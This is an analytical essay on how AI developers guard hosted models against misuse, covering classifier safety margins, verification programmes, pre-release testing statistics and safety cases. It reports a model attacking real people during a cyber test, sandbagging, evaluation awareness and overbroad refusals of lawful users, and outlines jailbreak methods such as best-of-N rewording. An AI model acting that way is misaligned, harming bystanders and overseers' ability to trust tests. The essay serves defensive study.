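Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how classifiers handle such requests in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. The scheme divides cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. A request for a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) counts as harmful. A request to find flaws counts as ambiguous, because a defender may need to know about them. The classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests and, as a "safety margin", some that Anthropic knows are probably benign.

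The margin exists because classifiers make mistakes. A small error that could otherwise let a harmful request through will instead let through one that is probably harmless. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a minor jailbreak only gets a user into the margin. Anthropic distinguishes this from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June, though Anthropic thought it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant.

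The safety margin also blocks some requests from lawful users. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and warn that restricting a capability can reduce legitimate use more than misuse. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected the false alarms to frustrate people. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work but still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. According to a figure Wybitul cites, an earlier Anthropic system wrongly refused about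 0.5% of queries.

A flagged user may still get an answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications now send flagged cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. This makes the blocking less disruptive for lawful users, but it's unclear how much some of it achieves. When Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, Opus 4.8 could also identify them, as could Kimi K2.7, an earlier model in the same family as the Kimi K3 in Reflection AI's trial. The classifier therefore matters most for tasks that only the stronger model can do, though Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might refuse a flagged request.

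The requests themselves don't determine how wide the classifiers' safety margin should be. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, about the company's scheme for giving its strongest models to organisations that protect critical software, calls safeguards that are both strong and precise enough "a major challenge". Anthropic has since loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. An inspector could measure how often the classifiers block a fixed set of test requests, but couldn't tell whether the decisions on ambiguous requests were correct, because that depends on who sent them and why.

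### What happens when dangerous users are rare

Even a very accurate screen flags mostly harmless people if almost everyone it examines is harmless. In an invented example, a hosted model has 100 million users, 100 of whom intend serious harm. A screen catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 99 dangerous users, misses one, and also flags about 100,000 harmless people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is dangerous.

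In general, let b be the share of users who are dangerous, s the share of dangerous users that the screen catches, and f the share of harmless users that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). In the example, b is one in a million, so catching all 100 dangerous users instead of 99 would hardly change the result. For half of the flagged people to be dangerous, the screen would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless user in a million, one-thousandth of its rate in the example.

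The developer could close every flagged account. This would shut out about a thousand lawful users for each dangerous one, but those lawful users would make up only 0.1% of its customers, and some people would consider that acceptable to prevent a nerve agent attack. The developer could instead have staff investigate each flagged account. At half an hour per case, 100,000 cases would take 50,000 hours, roughly a year's work for thirty people, which a large company can afford.

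Investigators make mistakes too, especially if they see only the same ambiguous messages. If they recognise 90% of the dangerous users and misjudge 1% of the harmless ones, they will close about 89 dangerous accounts and 1,000 harmless ones. They will also clear about ten dangerous users, so eleven will have access instead of one.

These figures count each user once, but classifiers usually judge requests. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests at random, a programmer who sent a thousand requests would have about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice the errors would cluster, so a security engineer might be wrongly flagged every day and a novelist never. A dangerous user with a 1% chance of getting past the classifier on each independent attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Those attempts would also set off about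 ninety-nine alarms, which should draw attention if they all come from one account.

Screening can still greatly reduce the risk, even when most flags are wrong. In the earlier example, ten groups a year used a model in their plots, and the model added an expected $100 million in annual losses. A screen that kept 99% of such groups from the capability would cut that to $1 million, which might turn an unreasonable risk into a reasonable one. A screen that kept out 90% would cut it to $10 million. But the developer can't observe what share of dangerous users its screen stops, because it doesn't know how many it misses.

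### What location and identity documents show

The text of a request doesn't reveal its purpose, so a developer might look for better evidence in facts about the person. Location is the easiest to collect, because a provider can see the internet address a request comes from, and the address usually indicates a country. However, it shows where the connection entered the public network, which may not be where the user is. It also doesn't show the user's nationality, and Anthropic had to suspend two models for everyone in June 2026 when a government order excluded foreign nationals.

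Location can be more useful for tying an account to a known organisation. Approved customers can use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model specialised in security work, only from internet addresses on an agreed list. This is evidence that a request came through the customer's network, though it doesn't show which employee sent it or why.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives security professionals access with fewer restrictions. Individual applicants must show an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. If the check works, it establishes that the person in front of the camera matches a genuine document, which provides a name. Wybitul estimates that such checks cost under $2 a user, and expects them to deter some people and help investigators after an incident.

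The man with the nerve agent could pass this check with his own passport. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers compare users with lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and organisations under US trade restrictions, much as exporters check their customers. But such lists include only people who have already been identified, and he may never have committed a crime. The threat of later arrest may deter him, unless he expects to die in the attack or a government protects him. The check is also made on one particular day, and he may form his plan a year later.

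### Vetted organisations and separate products

Developers can learn more about an organisation than about an individual who has only shown a passport. Anthropic and OpenAI now both run programmes that check customers and relax the safeguards for those who pass. Anthropic's programme has three levels of access for cybersecurity. OpenAI's, called Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red, and requires a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. The table shows OpenAI's programme as of the end of November 2026 and Anthropic's as of the start of December.

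| Level of access | Who can apply | What the company considers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, business registration for organisations, a description of the work | No default limit on users; defensive work only |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence such as accreditation, certified testers or past reports | 75 users |
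| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems, reviewed with the US government | 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity, intended use and risk | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, its newest general models, keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Identity, intended use and risk | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

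Anthropic's checks are strictest where the possible damage is greatest. Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. These systems are close to the targets SB 1047's drafters had in mind. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public register, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons an organisation might not get access, including the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the organisation to hand over access, and a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or police.

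Such vetting can establish that a firm exists, that it does security work and that its testers are qualified, but some of the evidence comes from the customer. Applicants for Red Team Access state that they run background checks on staff, and in-house testing teams confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Anthropic vets the organisation, whose administrator then chooses which members of the approved team get access. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation. A dishonest employee could therefore get access because the firm itself has a good record.

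A professional qualification has another drawback as evidence of safety. It shows that a person is skilled, and a model can add more danger by helping skilled people than by helping novices, as in the previous section's example. A certificate makes a lawful purpose more plausible, because most certified testers work for a living, but the few who mean harm are better equipped to cause it.

A developer can also offer separate products to vetted users and everyone else. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from November 2026 and follow the same arrangement. Anyone with a suitable plan can use Fable 5.2, while Mythos 5.2 is limited to customers who pass a verification programme. Anthropic can therefore set a wide safety margin for the public and a narrower one for professionals. The public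 version still has the capability, so a universal jailbreak of Fable could expose much of what Mythos can do.

OpenAI also sells a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, which finds exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Staying within scope helps prevent accidents, but a malicious researcher can set a malicious scope. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks. Ordinary users have no access to it. But Daybreak Red also reduces refusals on the general GPT-6.2 models, so OpenAI still depends on safeguards to restrict what the public can do with those models.

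Biology has similar programmes. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their proposed uses, and directs those that need its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to a separate application. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for beneficial research, and considers an institution's biosafety and security controls. Good controls make theft and accidents less likely, but they don't show what an authorised scientist intends.

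Some products don't give the customer direct use of the model. Under Anthropic's rules, an approved security firm can use Claude on a customer's behalf and deliver a finished report, so the customer never sends the model a request or sees its raw output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a wider release of Mythos 5 through the company's own security product, and later through partners' defence tools. A tool that only examines and repairs code leaves less room for misuse than an open conversation. It may still find flaws in software that other people use, so the provider has to consider whose code the tool examines and who receives the results.

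Vetting also goes wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had corrected a technical error in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue access from the people affected. They could reapply if OpenAI invited them to, but otherwise they couldn't retry or appeal, and support staff couldn't change a result. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person described having access for more than a month, losing it because of the error and then failing the new check. If that account is accurate, two checks within weeks of each other gave opposite results for the same person, and an outsider can't tell which was right.

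### How people get round exclusion

Checks on a person work only if that person keeps using the account. A customer can lend an account, sell access to it or lose control of it, and someone else's requests then appear to come from a customer the provider has already approved. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to share or resell access. Anthropic requires approved organisations to use multi-factor authentication, and from 15 December 2026 its Defense Access customers can no longer use long-lived access keys, which a thief could copy. These measures make theft harder but do much less to stop a customer who is willing to share access.

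Some attackers already use resold access to AI models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the agency had seen a rise in these attacks since September. It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other programs send requests to a model, so a reseller's customers can use a hosted model without their own account with its provider.

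The hacking software was a defensive tool designed for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. Criminals then used it on other people's systems.

The NCSC's warning is evidence that attackers can obtain AI models despite the checks, but it doesn't show that the vetted programmes have failed. According to Martin, the agency said that none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new and that their tools gave them no new capability. Attackers may use cheap models and old weaknesses partly because they can't get the best models. In that case, the programmes are keeping the strongest capabilities from attackers, while other AI systems still help people do a great deal of damage.

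Keeping a capability from one person is harder when they spread their requests over a long time or over several models. Each provider sees only the requests sent to it, and each request may look harmless. A provider that keeps records can connect requests from one account, but it can't connect them with requests to a competitor's model or to a model on the user's own computer.

The developer of an open-weight model can't exclude anyone, because people who hold a copy can remove its safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that disabling the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion took trivial effort. To keep a hazardous capability from one person, the developer therefore has to keep it from everyone, by removing it before release or not releasing the model.

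Open weights also limit how long the developer of a hosted model can keep a capability exclusive. Once an open model has the same capability, the people the developer excluded can use that model instead. Anthropic says its early release of Mythos to selected defenders gave them "a window of time" to repair flaws before similar models reached the public or malicious actors. Defenders can do a lot of good in that time, even if exclusion only delays attackers.

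### Whether verified access solves the problem

Despite these weaknesses, Wybitul argues that verified access can solve the problem. Under the proposal, experts would divide sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a check for each. In biology, users might need an identity document to get instructions for a common gene-editing technique, and a biosafety certificate to get answers about the surface proteins of viruses. The system would classify the model's answer, look up the user's credentials, and withhold the answer if they were insufficient. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what its models could do and more on verifying who used their most sensitive capabilities.

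Wybitul's argument is strongest for lawful users whom the system would otherwise refuse. If a developer asks for credentials only in those cases, some people get answers they would have been refused, and nobody loses access they had before. The hospital engineer, for instance, can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Granting this access need not reduce safety much if the checks deter nearly all adversaries.

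Verification could also stop people who divide a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, because every question in a restricted category would require a credential, however it was worded. But some people would have to verify themselves for answers they can now get freely. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that restricted every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The burden would fall unevenly, because a virologist might need verification for most of a day's work. A researcher in a country that doesn't issue the required certificate might not get access at all. Wybitul acknowledges this problem and the danger of surveillance when a company links people's real names to their questions. The framework is also an untested proposal, although the companies' programmes now use parts of it.

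Wybitul himself says the harm in an ambiguous request depends on who made it and for what purpose. Passports and certificates are good evidence of who made it, but only indirect evidence of the purpose. Shah and colleagues claim less for restricted access. They say it gives attackers fewer opportunities, and they treat it as one layer of protection alongside training, monitoring and security for the model's weights.

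The earlier invented example shows how much this layer might help. If 1 million of the 100 million users pass a strict check and only 10 of the 100 dangerous people are among them, the other 90 can use only the public product, with its wider safety margin. Applying the same screen to the verified group would then wrongly flag about 1,000 people and catch nearly all of the 10. About one flagged person in a hundred would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand before, and staff could investigate every case thoroughly.

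This would be a large improvement, and a court might reasonably count it as evidence that the developer had taken care. But it assumes that only 10 dangerous people pass the check. If 50 of them have suitable jobs and clean records, the developer has given a version with fewer safeguards to half of the people it most wanted to exclude. An inspector could confirm from the developer's files that all 1 million users had shown the right documents, but those files would look the same whether 10 or 50 dangerous people had passed.

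## What tests before release can prove

The third premise is that tests before release can find a breach of the rule but can't rule one out. Developers and governments now test new models extensively, so an inspector would have plenty of results to read. Some of these results are strong evidence of what a model can do, but much weaker evidence that nobody will manage to misuse it.

### Capability tests, safeguard tests and risk judgements

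A capability test measures what a model can do with its safeguards turned off. The developer gives the model hard tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. A safeguard test checks whether people can still get the model's help with such tasks when the safeguards are on. The testers, or red team, try to get past the refusals and classifiers as attackers would. A risk judgement combines both kinds of result with assumptions about who will attack, how long they will persist and how much damage they could do.

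According to Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind uses capability tests to check whether a model needs safeguards and red teaming to check whether those safeguards are good enough. If a model clearly lacks a dangerous capability, its developer can argue from that alone that it won't enable the harm in question. Testing works best in this case. If a model without safeguards fails at basic chemistry however testers prompt it, an inspector can be fairly confident that it won't help anyone make a nerve agent. The most advanced models no longer fail at basic chemistry.

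Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports capability and safeguard results for the same underlying model. With the safeguards off, Anthropic gave the model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs scripts. The model ran code of its own choosing in more than half of the cases. When Anthropic repeated the test with Fable 5's safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns. However, these were ordinary runs of the benchmark, in which nobody was trying to disguise the work.

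The ban in SB 1047 depends on whether the risk of critical harm is unreasonable, so applying it requires a judgement about risk. Other parts of the bill cover capability and safeguards, which both bear on that judgement. In AGORA's text of the bill, a developer has to assess before release whether its model is "reasonably capable" of causing or enabling such a harm, which is close to a capability test. The developer's testing procedure also has to take safeguards into account "as appropriate". The bill doesn't specify how to turn the results into a level of risk, and researchers don't have a settled method either. Shah and colleagues write that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

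For now, companies use judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls such decisions "a function of vibes" and says that the company gathers data, the numbers go up, and then it decides. He agreed with Anthropic's decision on biology for Mythos 5.2 but wanted to know what higher score would have changed it.

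### What a run of failures shows

One success is enough to show that a model can do something. Mythos 5, tested without safeguards, wrote a working exploit for an outdated version of the Firefox browser in 221 of 250 trials.

Failures are harder to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early versions of Mythos 5 attack a simulated industrial control system, and they never completed the attack. The older Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos 5 may be worse at this task, or the result may be due to chance. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 3% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance.

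More trials narrow the range of plausible success rates. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n do fail, the largest p still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model's safeguards go through 10,000 independent random trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, testers would see no failures less than one time in twenty. A popular hosted model might face a million hostile attempts, and at a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, about 300 of them would succeed. The true number could be zero, since the calculation gives only an upper limit. To lower that limit to one expected success in a million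 attempts, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

Three hundred successes might not lead to even one disaster, because a single answer is seldom enough to make a weapon and most people who get such an answer will fail at some later stage. But the developer would still have to show this with evidence from outside the test.

### Attackers who choose their requests

The rule of three applies only if hostile attempts resemble a random draw from the same pool as the tests, but attackers choose what to send. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets past the safeguards. Ten thousand random trials would miss it about 90% of the time, and the developer would report no failures and a bound of 3 in 10,000. That bound would be correct for random requests, but not for requests from people who know the wording. If somebody finds it after a long search and posts it on a forum, everyone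 who reads the post can send it, and nearly all who do will succeed.

Attackers also adapt. Someone whose request almost worked can change it slightly and try again, so each refusal may help with the next attempt, whereas random trials don't build on one another.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. If testers produce 10,000 requests by rewording 50 questions, and the classifier treats every version of a question alike, they have in effect run about 50 trials. The upper bound on the success rate is then 6%, which would allow 60,000 successes in a million attempts. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one monitoring system missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

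For these reasons, red teams usually search for weaknesses and record how long the search takes. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers found a way past every system they examined, but that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Anthropic tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards with its own red team, outside testers including AISI, and a bug bounty, which pays people who find weaknesses. It concluded that the safeguards were extremely difficult but not impossible to break, and later reported that US government testers also thought them extraordinarily strong.

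The time a red team needs to get past the safeguards is more informative than a failure rate from random trials, because the testers are doing what attackers do. A rise from minutes to hours would deter somebody acting on impulse. It would not necessarily deter a group that has spent a year planning an attack, and the test doesn't measure which kind of attacker is more common. Shah and colleagues note that a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers, so they give the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version of them. This is sensible, but nobody knows how large the advantage must be to match what thousands of people could find in a year of searching.

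### Abilities the testers don't draw out

A capability test measures the tester's skill as well as the model's, because a better prompt or tool may produce a better result. Sometimes the difference is small. In the Chrome test, Anthropic tried automatically telling the model to keep going whenever it stopped early, and the average score rose only from 10.44 to 10.75 out of 16.

Some test set-ups may understate what a model can do. Mowshowitz quotes an account of a biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 in which the teams reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these partly to the product and its tools, and not necessarily to the model's ability. No team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. An attacker with better software might score higher with the same model, but we can't tell from the exercise how much higher.

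Testers also can't always give a model everything an attacker would. AISI gave AI agents internet access during cybersecurity tests, to match an attacker's tools. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began watching tests as they ran. By the start of October 2026 it was able to resume most of its work. These are good precautions, but criminals won't take them, so a safely run test may understate what a criminal could do with the model.

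A model might also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reports that as of January 2026 AISI had found that some models could sandbag when testers told them to, but had no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously.

### Abilities that change after release

Even a perfect capability test measures a model only as it was when tested, with the tools it had then. SB 1047 uses the term "post-training modification" for later changes to what a model can do, including further training, access to new tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. A developer's safety protocol must describe in detail how its tests assess the risks from such modifications.

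Before release, a developer can test some of the changes that users might make later. It can train the refusals out of a copy, connect the copy to a search engine and repeat the capability tests. But it can't test the model with software that doesn't exist yet. Two years later, a user might connect a model that is poor at predicting how a molecule will behave to a new chemistry program that predicts it well. The original test results would still be accurate, but the combination could do things that nobody had tested. The developer of a hosted model can limit further training and some tools, and can withdraw the model if it learns of a dangerous combination, but a developer that has released the model's weights can do neither.

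More computing can have a similar effect without any change to the model. If a model finds a working cyberattack in 1% of its attempts, someone who can pay for 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one. Repeated attempts help when the attacker can check results easily, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works. They help the man with the nerve agent much less, because he would have to try each suggested synthesis by hand. Anthropic limited each run of its Chrome test to 300 turns, but an attacker with more money could allow 3,000. A developer therefore has to estimate how much computing attackers can afford over the years the model is in use.

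### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation examines whether a model acts as its developer intends, often by giving it a chance to misbehave. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

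The 96% figure measures how often Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility, not whether it was convinced or acted differently as a result. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to showing an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of the company's automated behaviour tests of Mythos 5.2 received a high score for awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A high score means that evidence from inside the model links its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. But cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

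These findings concern what a model does on its own initiative, whereas misuse tests measure how it responds to a malicious user. The man with the nerve agent doesn't need the model to have bad intentions. In capability tests, a model's awareness that it is being tested matters if it leads the model to hide what it can do. In safeguard tests, the main worry is that a model that suspects a test might refuse the red team more often than it would refuse the public. A separate classifier should be less affected. In Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, though, the first screen reads the main model's internal activity before passing suspicious traffic to a separate classifier, so the safeguards aren't entirely independent of the main model.

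Anthropic has some direct evidence on whether refusals depend on a model's awareness of being tested. In 200 test scenarios where Mythos 5 was unusually likely to mention being tested, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns it had associated with that awareness. One of these interventions made the model mention tests less often and cooperate more with human misuse. Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons stayed at low rates throughout. This is reassuring about requests for help with such weapons, though the intervention may have changed more than the model's awareness. It also suggests that tests of less extreme requests can make a model look safer than it is.

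Tests can also overstate harm, because a model that believes it is in a test may do more harm than it otherwise would. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the case in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during AISI's cybersecurity test. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and attacked them. They advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of a problem anyway.

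Extreme requests may look like tests to a model even when they are real. If a model would suspect a test even when an actual terrorist asked about nerve agents, its behaviour in tests might be a fair guide to its behaviour in use. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet tell whether this is so, because it has no good source of comparable real conversations.

### Arguing from the evidence

Engineers often have to approve systems that they can't test under every condition. One way to do this is to write a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The writer starts with a broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones that people can check or dispute. This answers much of the third premise, because a developer that can show the remaining risk is small doesn't have to show that no jailbreak exists.

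In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) apply the method to a hypothetical hosted model that could help novices cause a large-scale harm. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps an attacker would need. A red team tries to get answers with the safeguards on, while the developer records how many requests each tester fulfils and how long it takes. The developer adds the time an attacker would have lost to a ban rather than banning the testers' accounts, and estimates that time from a separate test of how people get round bans.

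The developer then uses time to estimate risk. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the damage from each success, p(t) the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. The expected annual damage is R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, and the model's contribution is R with the model minus R without it. Safeguards lower the risk by making each attempt take longer, so more people give up.

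In this invented example, ten groups a year start a plot. Any group that finishes its preparations has a 3% chance of success, and each success does $1 billion of damage. The table shows how the time required affects the expected damage.

| Situation | Time to prepare | Groups that persist | Expected annual damage | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 30 weeks | 1 | $30 million | – |
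| Model without safeguards | 10 weeks | 4 | $120 million | $90 million |
| Model with safeguards that take 15 weeks to evade | 25 weeks | 2 | $60 million | $30 million |

If the acceptable limit is $50 million a year, the model passes with its safeguards and fails without them. The red team's results support the estimate that attackers need 15 weeks to evade the safeguards. If they need only 5 weeks, and three groups persist through a total of 15 weeks of preparation, the model adds $60 million a year and fails. The same happens if the red team is right but twenty groups start each year instead of ten, with the same share giving up. No test of the model can measure how many groups will start.

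The next table condenses the argument of Clymer and colleagues and marks the steps that rest on judgement.

| Step in the safety case | Main support | Does it rest on judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping novices along one known route is the only way the model could push risk above the limit | Experts' reading of capability tests | Yes |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert opinion | Yes |
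| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | Comparison of the two systems | Partly |
| The red team is more capable than a typical novice attacker, and as well equipped | Records of hiring, pay and access | Partly, since nobody has met the attackers |
| The model behaves in tests as it will in use | Arguments about the model's goals and its ability to deceive | Yes |
| The estimate for account bans is cautious | A second red team, with an allowance for illegal methods | Partly |
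| The calculation overstates the risk if anything | Expert estimates | Yes |
| The developer will correct a growing risk within a month | Written policies | Partly, since a policy is a promise |
| The estimated risk is below the limit | Arithmetic | No, once the other steps are granted |

An inspector could check much of this by reading contracts to see whether the testers were skilled and whether the developer paid them well for getting past the safeguards. Other steps depend on experts, who may disagree. The first step matters a lot because novices in the example are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. This leaves skilled groups out of the calculation, though they may gain more from a model.

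The step about behaviour in tests has also become harder to defend. Clymer and colleagues supported it partly with evidence from 2024 that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A developer making the same case for Mythos 5.2 would have to address the newer findings on test awareness. The developer could still use their other argument, that a model is unlikely to have goals that would be served by helping a novice cause a disaster.

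Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and that some of its assumptions are false, but they argue that a developer can choose cautious values. But estimates that always err on the high side would block models whose real risk is acceptable. The method also works poorly for fast attacks. In one of their simulations, risk exceeds the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a developer that reacts within a month is in time. But a cyberattack that needs only a few answers from the model could be over in a day.

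A detailed safety case that states its assumptions can still give a court good evidence on whether the developer took reasonable care, and an opponent can challenge the weakest assumptions. But it can show that the risk itself was reasonable, as the ban in SB 1047 seems to require, only if those assumptions are correct.

### Records and outside testers

An outsider who doubts a result can try to repeat the test. SB 1047 would have helped by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail to be repeated, and to keep those records for as long as the model was available plus five years. Current practice falls short of this. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, and others on very large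 computing budgets or on versions of the model that the public can't use. Simula found similar practices at other leading companies.

A legal duty to give inspectors the software and the right version of the model could fix much of this. Replication would then catch invented results, careless mistakes and flattering summaries. It would do less to find weaknesses that the original tests missed, because a tester who repeats the same 10,000 requests will probably get the same refusals. Red teaming is also hard to replicate exactly, since the developer repairs the weaknesses that the first team found, and the second team may be better or worse at finding them.

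Independent testers can search in new places, but what they learn depends on their access. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, the research group METR assessed its ability to do AI research. The assessment didn't cover misuse, but it shows the terms on which outside testers can work. METR (2026) was unpaid, used the model through an API and received some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. METR based its observations on an early version of the model and dated them 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. An inspector would have to confirm that the released model was no more capable than the version METR had tested, and for a misuse test would also have to compare the safeguards. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both reliable evaluation and the verification of a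 model's properties as unsolved technical problems.

Clymer and colleagues expect testing to continue after release, when many more people can look for jailbreaks and share them. Safeguards that held up against a small red team may then weaken within weeks. Their hypothetical developer keeps its red team working, has it look for jailbreaks that others have posted or put up for sale, and restricts access if the estimated risk gets too close to the limit. The developer would therefore get part of its evidence that the model was safe to release only after people had started using it.

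## What can be checked after release

Once a hosted model is in use, its developer has a record of what real people asked it and what it answered, which no test can supply. According to the fourth premise, this evidence comes late, covers only part of what happened, and stays mostly with the developer.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What an outsider can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
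| Request logs | The developer, a cloud company or the customer | Often 30 days, longer if flagged, sometimes not at all | Nothing without access |
| Account bans | The developer | As long as the developer chooses | That a banned user lost access, if the user complains |
| Misuse reports | Anyone, once the developer publishes them | Indefinitely | Technical details of some cyberattacks, little else |
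| Incident reports | A government office | Set by law or by the office | Usually only published summaries |
| Traces of an attack | Victims and police | Until somebody deletes or discards them | Much about the attack, less about the model |

Police investigating the man with the nerve agent could find his receipts, his glassware and perhaps a saved conversation on his laptop. If he had deleted the conversation, they would have to ask the developer, whose copy might also be gone. In the previous section's safety case, an attacker who had to evade the safeguards needed 25 weeks to prepare. A developer that deleted unflagged requests after 30 days would have only about the last four weeks of them on the day of the attack. If the man had got his missing step in the second month without being flagged, the developer would no longer have that request.

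### How developers search their logs

A classifier that judges one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, the attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times, hoping that one version gets past the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes another example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation alone could come from the hospital engineer. To notice the combination, a developer has to store the requests, link those that seem to come from the same person, and run automated searches over the whole collection. Staff can then investigate whatever the searches flag.

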